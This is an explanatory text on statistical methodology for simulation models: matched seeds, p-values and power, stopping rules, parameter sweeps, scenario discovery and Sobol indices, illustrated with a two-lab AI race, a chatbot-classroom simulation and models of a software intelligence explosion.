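Matched comparisons also need the same starting state, and intending to use the same seed doesn't guarantee it. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated a class of 20 students who could take their worries to friends or to an AI chatbot. They compared six chatbot styles, including affirming, solution-oriented and blaming, with a class that had no chatbot. In the original version, presented in September 2026, all seven 50-day runs were supposed to start from seed 42.

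No student in the seed-42 class could consult the chatbot on the first day, so all seven runs should have had the same averages that evening. But average stress was 0.279 in the class without a chatbot, 0.292 in four of the others and 0.303 in a fifth. These five runs had started from different classrooms, so nobody could tell whether the chatbot or the classroom had caused the later differences.

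Tamai and Dan withdrew the comparison and reran all seven conditions from the same stored classroom. They used a hash, a short code computed from the data, to confirm that the students' starting values were identical. Comparing averages would not have been enough, because different friendships can produce the same averages. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, describes a similar safeguard in which every run records a fingerprint of its set-up and the researchers compare only runs with equal fingerprints.

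The seven new runs were identical until day 7, when students first consulted the chatbot. The runs then stopped using the same random numbers at the same points, partly because a student who consults the chatbot uses one fewer random number than a student who doesn't. The new results still broadly agreed with the old ones. Of the 24 differences from the class without a chatbot, 21 kept their sign.

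The rerun still had only one run per condition. In it, the solution-oriented chatbot left the class happier and very slightly more self-reliant than no chatbot did. Tamai and Dan then repeated the comparison in ten independent classrooms. With the solution-oriented chatbot, happiness was higher in eight of them but, contrary to the rerun, self-reliance was lower in eight, and the differences were small. The affirming chatbot, which had raised dependence on AI in the rerun, did so in all ten classrooms, by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

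The sample size is ten classrooms, not 200 students, because students in the same class affect one another. If a chatbot had no effect, three classrooms would all change in the same direction a quarter of the time, while ten would do so only about once in 500.

### Why a small p-value shows little

Those last two figures are p-values, the probabilities that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In an experiment on people, each extra participant costs money, so a significant result usually reflects an effect of some size. In a simulation, the modeller can make almost any difference significant by adding runs.

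Suppose a policy raises a lab's win rate from 50 to 50.5 percent. With separate seeds, this difference becomes significant at the 5 percent level at about 77,000 runs per condition (from 0.005 = 1.96·√(0.5/n)). With perfectly matched seeds, about 1,200 pairs are enough. The policy changes the winner in about six of them, always in the lab's favour, which gives a p-value of 0.03. In both cases, the effect is significant but still only half a percentage point.

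White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014) make this argument in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, and add a second. A significance test starts from the hypothesis that the two versions don't differ, but the modeller programmed them differently and so already knows this is false. In one of their examples, the developers of a model of rocky reefs, where lobsters eat sea urchins, compared three equations for the lobsters' feeding in about 24,000 runs and obtained a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. They ignored it, compared the results by eye and concluded that the choice of equation had little effect. White and colleagues agree with ignoring the p-value, but instead of comparing by eye they would have measured the effect size and judged it against a difference that the modellers had decided beforehand would matter.

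The second argument is slightly overstated. In the two-lab race, slowing both labs by a fifth changes the model but never changes who wins, so the hypothesis that it makes no difference to the winner is true. The first argument still holds, and it is enough to rule out p-values as a measure of importance.

The theory behind significance tests is still useful for planning. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. For win rates near 50 percent and a smallest difference of interest d, the number of runs needed per condition is roughly

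n = (z₁ + z₂)²/(2d²),

where z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. The customary choices, a 5 percent level and 80 percent power, make these 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting a five-point difference then takes about 1,570 runs per condition. Secchi and Seri (2016), in *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, recommend a 1 percent level and at least 95 percent power for simulations, which raises the number to about 3,560. They reviewed 69 articles and found that most of the studies had too little power, while some had more than they needed.

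Thirty runs, a common choice, can reliably detect only large effects. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 runs of a simulated web forum with 30 samples from a real one. At the 1 percent significance level, this design had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.91 standard deviations. For win rates near 50 percent, that would be a gap of roughly 40 percentage points.

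In *When is Enough Enough?*, Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026) object to requests for power calculations as well as p-values, because they say both mainly reflect how many runs the researcher was willing to wait for. That objection is fair when someone calculates power after the runs, using the difference they found. But calculating power beforehand requires the modeller to name the smallest difference that matters, as White and colleagues also want. After the runs, the modeller can report the difference and its margin of error without a p-value.

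### When to stop

A modeller can also decide when to stop as the results come in, and Lofgren and colleagues propose doing this by tracking the variance. The modeller starts with at least 30 runs, divides the outcome's variance by its mean, multiplies by 100, and recalculates this figure after every further run. The modeller stops adding runs once the figure has changed by less than a preset threshold for a preset number of runs in a row. If the study has several outcomes, each must meet this condition. For paired runs, the outcome to track is the difference within each pair. Stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 is a mistake, because each new check raises the chance of a false positive.

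This rule is better than picking a round number, but the variance can settle long before the estimate is precise. For a win rate near 50 percent, the nth run changes the rate by about 50/n points, so a modeller using a threshold of 0.1 can stop soon after 500 runs, when the margin of error is still more than four points. The size of the change also depends on the units, since measuring finishing times in years instead of months divides it by 12.

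A simple way to set the number of runs is to choose the margin that the conclusion needs, estimate the variance from a pilot batch and calculate the number from those. A margin of two percentage points on a win rate near 50 percent takes about 2,400 runs. Another check is to compare repeated batches of the same size and increase the size until the batches agree. In the worked example in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019), batches of 100 runs were large enough.

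### Races with two typical endings

As with the Pólya urn, even a precise average can hide what individual runs do. Suppose half the runs of a race finish in early 2029, when one lab makes an early breakthrough, and the other half finish in early 2033. The average finish is early 2031, and 10,000 runs would estimate it to within about two weeks, although no run finishes that year. If a policy moved the average to early 2032, the policy might have delayed every finish by a year or made the early breakthrough half as likely. A modeller can distinguish these effects only by reporting how often each ending occurs and when the runs in each group finish.

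The same thing can happen within a single run. In the rerun by Tamai and Dan, a chatbot that stirred up students' anger left the class with an average happiness of 0.221, but that average didn't describe a typical student. Fourteen students had reached zero happiness, at which point the model has them stop attending school, and the other six averaged about 0.74. Those six were slightly happier than the students still attending in the class without a chatbot, who averaged 0.69, because the unhappiest students had already dropped out.

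*Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which simulates competition between agents with different moral types, reports for each setting the number of runs in which each type survived and the number in which all of them died out. These counts also have Monte Carlo error, and the study ran its baseline eight times and each of three altered settings four times. A type that survived all four runs of a setting could still have a true chance of survival below one half, since a type with a 47 percent chance would survive all four about one time in twenty.

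## How should parameter values be swept?

Repeating a run with new seeds shows how chance affects the outcome, but every repeat uses the same lead and the same growth rates. To test whether a conclusion depends on those values, the modeller has to change them. If only one input is uncertain, the modeller can run the model at several points across its range. With ten uncertain inputs, there are far too many combinations to run them all, so the modeller needs a rule, called a design, for choosing which ones to try.

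### How one-at-a-time tests miss a reversal

The simplest design is to vary one input at a time, moving it to the bottom and top of its range and returning it to its baseline value before going on to the next. Suppose the finish in the two-lab race is at 100 times A's starting level. In the baseline, A starts at 1.5 times B's level and B grows 5 percent faster, so A wins. A's lead, the ratio of its starting level to B's, could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2, and the ratio of B's growth rate to A's could be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.08. At the baseline growth ratio, B wins only if the lead is below 1.26, so A wins across the whole range of leads. At the baseline lead, B needs a growth ratio above 1.088, so A wins across that range too, and the test finds no reversal.

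Yet B wins if the lead is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.08, because the smaller lead lowers B's threshold to 1.057. A modeller who reported that A wins throughout both ranges would therefore be wrong, although B wins in only about 3 percent of the combinations within them if all are equally likely.

Part of the trouble is that the test recorded only the winner. If A grows at a rate of 1.00 a year, it finishes 61 days before B in the baseline. Cutting the lead to 1.3 reduces that margin by 50 days, and raising the ratio to 1.08 reduces it by 48. Subtracting both reductions predicts that B wins by 37 days when both inputs change, and the actual margin is 36. Recording the margin in the one-at-a-time test would therefore have shown that the two changes together could reverse the result. The prediction works because the two inputs hardly interact in their effect on the margin.

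Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, use geometry to make a more general case against varying one input at a time. Suppose the inputs are rescaled so that their ranges form a cube with the baseline at its centre. A one-at-a-time test samples only the lines from the centre to the middle of each face, so all its points lie inside the ball that just touches the faces. This ball fills 52 percent of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25 percent with ten. Saltelli (2016) likens this to total blindness about how the model behaves when its inputs vary freely.

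Most combinations of inputs can lie outside the ball even when each input is probably near its baseline value, which makes the corners of the cube improbable. If each of ten inputs follows a bell curve whose range ends two standard deviations from the baseline, only about 5 percent of combinations lie inside the ball, because a few of the ten are usually well off their baselines. The unexplored space does no harm if the effects of the inputs add up, as they nearly do for the margin in the two-lab race. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time tests for models proven to be linear, but few models of races are linear, and a winner-takes-all outcome never is.

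### When one-at-a-time tests are still useful

Venton and Wright (2024), in *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, note that 34 percent of the 280 highly cited papers reviewed by Saltelli and colleagues used one-at-a-time methods. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons, besides ignorance, why modellers use these methods. Modellers trust their baseline and don't like to stray far from it. A model is also more likely to crash when many inputs move at once, though Saltelli and colleagues consider this a benefit because each crash exposes a bug. Finally, an honest sweep may produce a wider range of outcomes than whoever commissioned the model wants.

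A good reason to change one input at a time is that the modeller then knows what caused any change in the result. This makes one-at-a-time tests useful for checking code. If giving B more computing power slows B down, the program probably has an error, and the modeller knows where to start looking. Barbedienne and colleagues point out that trying many values of the input, instead of just the two ends, also shows the shape of the response, including any threshold. And if each run takes a week, there may be time for only 21 runs to test ten inputs.

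A one-at-a-time test can also show that a conclusion is fragile, but not that it holds when several parameters change at once. A single change that produces a different winner is enough to show fragility, however few combinations the modeller has tried.

### Designs that move inputs together

A full grid runs every combination of a few chosen values. Using only the two ends of each input's range, the two-lab race takes four runs, and B wins one of them. Each further input multiplies the number of runs, and a grid of end points doesn't test the middle of any range. Grids can also give misleading proportions. In a five-by-five grid over the same ranges, B wins two of 25 runs, or 8 percent, when the true share is 3 percent, because so many of the grid's points lie on the edges.

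Random sampling is practical for models with many inputs because the precision of an estimated share depends on the number of draws, not the number of inputs. The modeller can also add more draws at any time. However, random points leave gaps and clumps. In the two-lab race, a sample of 100 draws misses B's winning region entirely about 5 percent of the time.

Latin hypercube sampling removes the gaps in each input's own range. For ten runs, the modeller divides each range into ten equally probable slices, draws one value from each slice, and matches the values of different inputs at random. In the two-lab race, exactly two of the ten runs have a lead below 1.44 and exactly two have a growth ratio above 1.064, but in 62 percent of such samples no run has both. The method therefore helps most when inputs act separately, and helps less in finding a reversal that needs two changes.

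A low-discrepancy sequence varies all inputs together and places each new point in a gap left by the earlier ones. In one dimension, it might start 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. Discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of points in any box and the share of the space that the box occupies. The Sobol' sequence is the most common choice and works best when the number of points is a power of two. Its first 16 points in two dimensions include exactly one where B wins, at a lead of 1.34 and a ratio of 1.075. Sixteen random draws would include no such point 62 percent of the time. The advantage over random draws shrinks when there are many inputs or when the outcome jumps, as it does when the outcome is who wins. Because the points aren't random, the usual formula for Monte Carlo error doesn't apply, but the modeller can estimate the error by randomising the sequence several times and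 comparing the results.

Morris screening changes one input at a time, but does so from many starting points. The modeller starts from a random combination of input values, moves one input by a fixed step, and records the change in the output divided by the step. The modeller then moves the next input without resetting the first, continues until every input has moved once, and repeats the procedure from a new random combination. This takes m(k + 1) runs for k inputs and m starting points. For each input, the average size of the recorded effects measures its influence, and their standard deviation measures how much that influence depends on where the step begins.

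In the two-lab race, raising the lead from 1.3 to 1.65 adds 87 days to A's margin if the growth ratio is 1.00, and 81 days if it is 1.08. Raising it from 1.65 to 2 at the higher ratio adds 65 days. All three effects are large and differ only moderately, so the lead would rank as important in a Morris screen. The modeller could not tell from the standard deviation why the effect varies, since curvature and interactions both increase it. Dismissing an input that matters is a more serious error, because the modeller may then fix its value in all later tests. Barbedienne and colleagues describe a variant that guards against this by taking extra samples for the inputs that appear weakest.

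| Design | Runs for ten inputs | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, two ends and a baseline | 21 | Any effect that needs two changes |
| Full grid, two values each | 1,024 | Anything between the ends of a range |
| Full grid, five values each | 9.8 million | Features between grid points |
| Random sampling | Modeller's choice | Small regions, through bad luck |
| Latin hypercube sampling | Modeller's choice | Small regions that depend on several inputs |
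| Low-discrepancy sequence | Modeller's choice, preferably a power of two | Small regions when there are many inputs |
| Morris screening, 20 starting points | 220 | Which inputs interact with which |

The modeller should also consider whether they may need to add runs later. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, warn that the Morris method, among others, builds its sample for a fixed number of runs, which makes it difficult to add more. For Latin hypercubes, they suggest generating perhaps 1,000 combinations at the start and running them in batches of 100. The sample will not have one point in each slice of every parameter's range until the modeller has run the whole set.

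If the simulation runs fast and has only a few inputs, a sensible default is to run all the corners of the parameter space and then a low-discrepancy or random sample of the interior. If there are dozens of inputs, Morris screening can first reduce the number to sweep.

### Where ranges come from

Even a well-designed sweep gives unreliable results if its parameter ranges are badly chosen. Newman and colleagues compared seven methods of sensitivity analysis on three environmental models and found the choice of ranges particularly critical. In a crop model, some combinations of parameter values produced plants with unreasonably large leaf areas, so they narrowed the ranges and ran the analysis again. They also cite a proposal to treat the ranges as uncertain by drawing many sets of ranges and repeating the analysis for each.

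Ranges usually come from measurements, expert judgement or the spread of published estimates. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used all of these and explained each choice. Their model has only one lab, and asks how fast AI software would improve once AI had taken over all of the lab's research. Computing power stays constant. Software recently doubled every three months, by their estimate, and the first doubling after full automation takes three months divided by an initial speed-up. Each later doubling time equals the one before it multiplied by

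2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero when no further improvement is possible. The input p measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work in parallel, and affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down.

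| Key input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The fourth input, p, ranges from 0.15 to 0.6 with a median of 0.3. With all four inputs at their medians, the first doubling takes 11 days and the next takes 3.4 percent less time. Progress stops accelerating a sixth of the way to the limit, when r has fallen to 1.

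The range for r starts from Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency in training computer vision models doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden reached their median of 1.2 through five adjustments, which first raised the figure to 4 and then lowered it. One adjustment doubles r because more efficient training also produces more capable models. For this step, they cite small machine learning experiments that suggest a multiplier of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Using these figures instead of 2 gives medians for r of about 1.0 and 1.5. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the adjustments, and the final range, from a third of the median to three times the median, is a judgement.

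Davidson and Houlden drew on surveys and published disagreement to set their range for the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers gave direct estimates that imply a tenfold speed-up of software progress, while their answers about separate sources of speed-up imply 28-fold. A simple economic model gives 15-fold. AI 2027 had estimated fivefold for an AI that matches the best human coders and 417-fold for one that surpasses the best human researchers. Davidson and Houlden set their median at 8, below most of these figures, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. This argument is reasonable, but it means the range does not simply summarise the estimates. Even a range that did would probably be too narrow, since published estimates often share data and methods.

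The distance to the limit has the least evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden listed ways AI could learn more efficiently than a human brain, guessed a factor for each, and reduced the high end to avoid double counting. They call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

### Uniform and log-uniform ranges

Two modellers who agree on a parameter's range can still get different answers if they assign different probabilities to the values within it. Under a uniform distribution, equal differences are equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 has the same probability as one between 30 and 32. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios instead, so 2 to 4 is as likely as 16 to 32. Davidson and Houlden use log-uniform distributions for the speed-up, r and p. A uniform distribution from 2 to 32 would raise the median speed-up from 8 to 17.

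The choice of distribution matters even more for r. Under the log-uniform distribution, the probability that r exceeds 1 is ln(3.6)/ln(9), or 58 percent, which matches the paper's statement that progress will probably (about 60 percent) accelerate at first. A uniform distribution over the same range gives 81 percent. The 60 percent figure therefore follows from the distribution chosen for r and can be calculated without running the simulation.

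Log-uniform distributions suit positive quantities that are uncertain by some factor, such as growth multipliers, and uniform distributions suit quantities that are uncertain by some amount. But whether a distribution is uniform depends on the units. Davidson and Houlden's distance to the limit is uniform from 6 to 16 powers of ten, so the efficiency gain itself is log-uniform. A doubling time that is uniform between two and six months does not give a uniform growth rate. In the two-lab race, replacing a uniform lead with a log-uniform one raises B's share of wins from 2.9 to 3.5 percent. If neither choice is clearly justified, the modeller can run both and report the difference.

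### Inputs that depend on each other

Most designs draw each input independently. Venton and Wright point out that a modeller who sets only the bounds and samples at random between them has assumed independent, uniform distributions, perhaps without noticing. In a race, that assumption can be wrong in ways that affect who wins. For example, a strong research staff might both keep a follower close behind the leader and help it grow faster. If the smallest lead in the two-lab race always came with the highest growth ratio, and the largest lead with the lowest, B would win in 12 percent of draws instead of 3 percent. With the opposite pairing, B would never win.

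If measurements of both inputs exist, the modeller can draw pairs of values from them or from a joint distribution fitted to them. The modeller can also draw one input first, then draw the other from a range that depends on the first. Discarding impossible combinations after sampling also works, but it changes the distribution of the remaining inputs, and the modeller should check by how much.

Sometimes the best solution is to choose different inputs. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r equals p/β, where β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Although β is more fundamental than r, they sample p and r because the available evidence concerns r, the ratio of growth in output to growth in research effort. If p is high, β must be high too, or the model would contradict that evidence. Their ranges for p and r allow β to range from 0.04 to 1.5. Drawing β from that interval independently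 of p would let r range from 0.1 to 14.4, far beyond the 0.4 to 3.6 that they consider plausible.

They treat the distance to the limit less carefully. This distance is the sum of two gaps, one of 2 to 6 powers of ten between AI and human learning and one of 4 to 10 between human learning and the limit. They add the ends to get a range of 6 to 16 and make every value in it equally likely. That would be correct if the two gaps always rose and fell together. If they were independent and each uniform, extreme totals would be rarer, and the probability of a distance above 14 would fall from 20 to 8 percent.

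### What the sweep found

Davidson and Houlden drew values for all four inputs together many times and ran the model on each draw. At least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year in 57 percent of runs and within four months in 41 percent. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in 18 percent of runs and within four months in 12 percent. They recommend taking at most one significant figure seriously.

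The ten-year result shows why the inputs have to be varied together. According to Davidson and Houlden, it occurs only if the limit is more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns to research stay favourable until software is close to that limit. Their plots of each key input's separate effect explain the mechanism well, but they cannot show how often both conditions hold.

In a variant, automation arrives gradually and the simulation starts earlier, so Davidson and Houlden raised the median of r to 1.7 and moved the limit three orders of magnitude further away. The share of runs with three years of progress in one year barely changed, from 56 to 59 percent, but the share with ten years of progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 percent. They attribute the rise to the new ranges, which is plausible, but the variant also changed the equations. Running the original equations with the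 new ranges would separate the two effects. They conclude that their main finding holds because ten years of progress in one year remains "somewhat unlikely". That description still fits, but the estimated probability almost doubled, which matters to anyone planning for that outcome.

### Searching for reversals

A modeller who wants to know where a conclusion fails can concentrate runs near the boundary between the parameter values where it holds and those where it fails, instead of spreading them over the whole space. The simplest method starts with one combination on each side and repeatedly tests the midpoint. With a lead of 1.3, for example, A wins the two-lab race at a growth ratio of 1.05 and B wins at 1.08. At the midpoint, 1.065, B wins, so the boundary lies between 1.05 and 1.065. Each further run halves the interval, and ten midpoint runs locate the boundary to within 0.00003.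 If the model includes random events, each midpoint needs enough runs to tell which side of the boundary it is on.

Halving also works when several inputs move at once. If the lead and the ratio both move in a straight line from the baseline towards the corner where B wins, the winner changes 63 percent of the way there, at a lead of 1.37 and a ratio of 1.069. Readers can compare these values with the evidence. But the method finds only one change of winner on each line, and the modeller must find a case where the conclusion fails before using it.

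Scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert set out in 2010, looks for regions of parameter values where failures occur. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes the aim as finding the states of the world in which a policy performs poorly. The modeller runs a large sample, labels each run as a failure or not, and searches for a simple description of the failures, such as "the lead is below 1.4 and the growth ratio is above 1.065".

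The usual search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) explain in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It considers cutting a thin slice from the top or bottom of each input's range, makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box, and repeats. The modeller then chooses one of the resulting boxes based on its coverage (the share of all failures that fall inside it) and its density (the share of runs inside it that are failures). A useful box should also restrict few inputs, so that people can understand it.

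Coverage and density usually pull against each other. In the two-lab race, where failure means that B wins, these boxes are among the options:

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Lead below 1.45 and ratio above 1.057 | 100% | 48% |
| Lead below 1.40 and ratio above 1.065 | 79% | 86% |
| Lead below 1.37 and ratio above 1.069 | 47% | 100% |

The largest box is best for a warning that should miss no case where B wins, even though A still wins in half of it. The smallest box is better for showing clearly how the conclusion fails. No box is perfect for both purposes, because B's winning region is roughly a triangle and the sides of a box are parallel to the axes. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen mention that rotating the axes can help, but the box then restricts combinations of inputs, which are harder to explain.

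Bryant and Lempert applied the method to a proposal that the United States get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. To find the conditions under which this would cost too much, they varied nine inputs, including the yield of biofuel crops and the price response of oil supply. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* follows their study in a worked example that starts with 882 runs, 89 of them failures. PRIM's first box contains 45 runs, all failures, so its density is 100 percent and its coverage 51 percent. But the box restricts six of the nine inputs, which makes it hard to explain to a policymaker.

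Some of those six restrictions may be due to chance in the sample. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists overfitting among PRIM's drawbacks, along with the risk of settling on a box that is only locally the best. To guard against overfitting, Bryant and Lempert test whether each restriction raises the density by more than chance would. In a simulation, the box can also be checked more directly by drawing new combinations inside it, running them and counting the failures.

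Races complicate PRIM in two more ways. First, some inputs are categories, such as whether the danger ends with the first arrival or the last. Removing a category can discard a third of the runs, while a cut to a continuous input removes only a small share, so PRIM's basic rule tends to favour cutting categories. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen correct this by dividing the improvement by the number of runs removed. Second, a race between three labs has three possible winners, but standard PRIM handles only success and failure. Searching for each winner separately can produce boxes that overlap, leaving the winner there unclear. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen instead look for boxes in which most runs have the same outcome, whichever it is.

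## Which inputs decide the outcome?

A sweep can show how often a conclusion fails and for which combinations of inputs, but it doesn't directly show which input the modeller should measure better. In the two-lab race, a modeller with money for only one measurement would have to choose between A's lead and the growth rates. Sobol indices help with that choice by dividing the variance of the output among the inputs and their interactions.

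### Dividing the variance

Let Y be the output and X₁ to Xₖ the inputs, drawn independently of one another. E[Y] is the average of Y over all draws, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is its average over draws with one particular value of Xᵢ. The main effect of Xᵢ is how far that value moves the average:

fᵢ = E[Y | Xᵢ] − E[Y].

The interaction of two inputs is whatever remains of their joint effect after subtracting both main effects:

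fᵢⱼ = E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − E[Y].

Interactions of three or more inputs follow the same pattern, and all the terms together add up to Y − E[Y]. Because the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances also add up:

Var(Y) = ΣVᵢ + ΣVᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ.

The first-order Sobol index of an input is its own term as a share of the total:

Sᵢ = Vᵢ/Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ])/Var(Y).

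The first-order Sobol index, Sᵢ, is the expected share of the outcome's variance that would vanish if the modeller learned Xᵢ exactly. The total Sobol index, Tᵢ, adds to Sᵢ the shares from every interaction that involves Xᵢ. With three inputs, T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. Tᵢ also equals the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the modeller knew every input except Xᵢ.

An input with a high first-order index is worth measuring. If an input's total index is zero, the modeller can fix it anywhere in its range without affecting the output. A first-order index of zero does not justify this, because the input can still affect the output through interactions with other inputs, as can happen when the output is the product of two inputs.

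Suppose Y = X₁X₂, where both inputs are independent and have a mean of zero. For any value of X₁, the average of Y is X₁ times the average of X₂, which is zero. Knowing X₁ therefore doesn't change the expected output, so S₁ = 0. Likewise, S₂ = 0, so the interaction accounts for all the variance and both total indices are 1. For example, if each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, Y is equally likely to be 1 or −1 until both inputs are known.

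The result depends on both inputs having a mean of zero. If they instead have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same equation gives first-order indices of 0.44 each, and the interaction accounts for only 0.11 of the variance.

The choice of output matters as well. These are the shares for the two-lab race with the same finish and the same uniform ranges as in the earlier sweep:

| Output | Lead alone | Growth ratio alone | Interaction |
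|---|---|---|---|
| A's winning margin in days | 54% | 46% | Less than 0.1% |
| Which lab wins | 17% | 11% | 72% |

The lead and the growth ratio affect the margin almost independently. But B wins only when the lead is small and the growth ratio is high, so knowing only one of them usually doesn't help much in predicting who wins.

### Estimating the indices

Modellers can rarely calculate the indices by hand. The standard way to estimate them, pick-freeze, reuses values from two independent samples:

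1. Draw N combinations of the k inputs and store them in a table, P. Draw another N combinations and store them in a table, Q.
2. For each input i, copy P and replace column i with the same column from Q. This gives k hybrid tables.
3. Run the model on every row of P, Q and the hybrids.
4. Compare the outputs of matching rows.

A row of P and the matching row of hybrid i differ only in input i, so any difference between their outputs is due to that input. Half the average squared difference, divided by the variance of the output, estimates the total index:

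Tᵢ ≈ Σ(y_P − y_H)²/(2N·Var(Y)).

A row of Q and the matching row of hybrid i share only input i. If their outputs tend to be high or low together, that input must be the reason, and their covariance estimates Vᵢ:

Sᵢ ≈ Σy_Q(y_H − y_P)/(N·Var(Y)).

Subtracting y_P removes the part of the product that would be there even if the rows had nothing in common.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as who wins, the squared difference is 1 if the winner changes and 0 if it doesn't. The total index for input i is therefore the chance that redrawing that input changes the winner, divided by the chance that redrawing every input does.

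The method uses two original tables and k hybrids, one for each input. Each table has N rows, so the method takes N(k + 2) runs. If N is 1,000, a model with 8 inputs needs 10,000 runs and one with 33 inputs needs 35,000. *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models* (Rohr and Nardini, 2025) used an N of 512 for ten inputs to a simulation of tumour growth, which required 6,144 combinations of input values. To get the joint index of a group of inputs, the modeller replaces all their columns at once, which takes N more runs.

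Estimates of the indices have Monte Carlo error, which can make the estimate of a very small first-order index negative. The modeller can gauge this error by resampling the rows many times and recalculating the indices each time. Methods that need less computation may be enough for a rough ranking. Newman and colleagues found that the rankings from their seven methods generally agreed well, though they considered Sobol indices informative and easy to interpret.

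### Two conditions for an intelligence explosion

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies these indices to a model of a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress without any growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. The model does not include competitors, but whether such an acceleration is possible could determine how much a small lead is worth in a race between AI labs.

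In the model, AI improves its own development by raising its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency, which is the research output from one unit of computing power on those tasks. Raising capability alone is not enough, because a fixed stock of computing power then has to cover more and more tasks. But if capability doesn't rise, the tasks that only humans can do delay the rest of the research, however efficient AI becomes.

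Let M be the level of AI technology and R the output of research. Technology grows at the rate

g = δ·R^λ·M^(−β),

where δ is a constant, λ is below 1 if parallel researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Efficiency rises as M^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as M^(−μ).

With fixed computing power, the supply of AI labour also grows as M^η, which limits how fast R can grow. The human-only tasks impose a second limit, which grows as M^(μ/(1−σ)). Here σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. In the long run, R follows whichever limit grows more slowly. Substituting each limit into the equation for g shows that growth keeps accelerating only if

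λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. The efficiency returns correspond to r in Davidson and Houlden's model, applied to the efficiency of running AI.

Nobody can observe M, but if research and technology both grew steadily in the recent past, the returns are ratios of measurable growth rates:

efficiency returns = v/n

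capability returns = k·s·h/((1 − σ)·n).

The table defines these symbols and gives each input's first-order index for whether an explosion occurs. Growth rates are continuous annual rates, so a rate of 0.92 multiplies a quantity by about 2.5 each year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, v | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Log-normal | 0.45 |
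| Growth in research staff, n | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Log-uniform | 0.11 |
| Growth in time horizon, h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Log-normal | 0.00 |
| Software's share of that growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Uniform | 0.01 |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Log-uniform | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0.00–0.83 | Uniform | 0.02 |

The tail index, k, determines what share of research AI can do at a given time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, and that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). At the baseline k of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. Tadepalli estimated k from METR's timings of skilled people on 96 tasks. None took longer than 18.5 hours, so the data contain little information about the long tasks that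 matter most here.

At the baseline values, the efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45, so an explosion occurs, though the efficiency returns only just meet their condition. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs independently 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. With this many draws, the Monte Carlo error is only about 0.2 percentage points, but a small error does not make 49 percent the probability of an explosion.

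Those distributions also explain why the median of the capability returns across the draws is only 2.01. The midpoint of the uniform range for σ is about 0.42, far below the baseline of 0.61, and the median of k is about 0.99 instead of 1.31.

### What efficiency progress decides

Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. Since Tadepalli drew the inputs independently, these two shares and the interaction between efficiency progress and the rest must add up to 1:

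1 − 0.45 − 0.24 = 0.31.

The total index for efficiency progress is therefore 0.45 + 0.31 = 0.76. Redrawing that input alone would change the result in about 38 percent of draws, compared with 50 percent when redrawing all six inputs.

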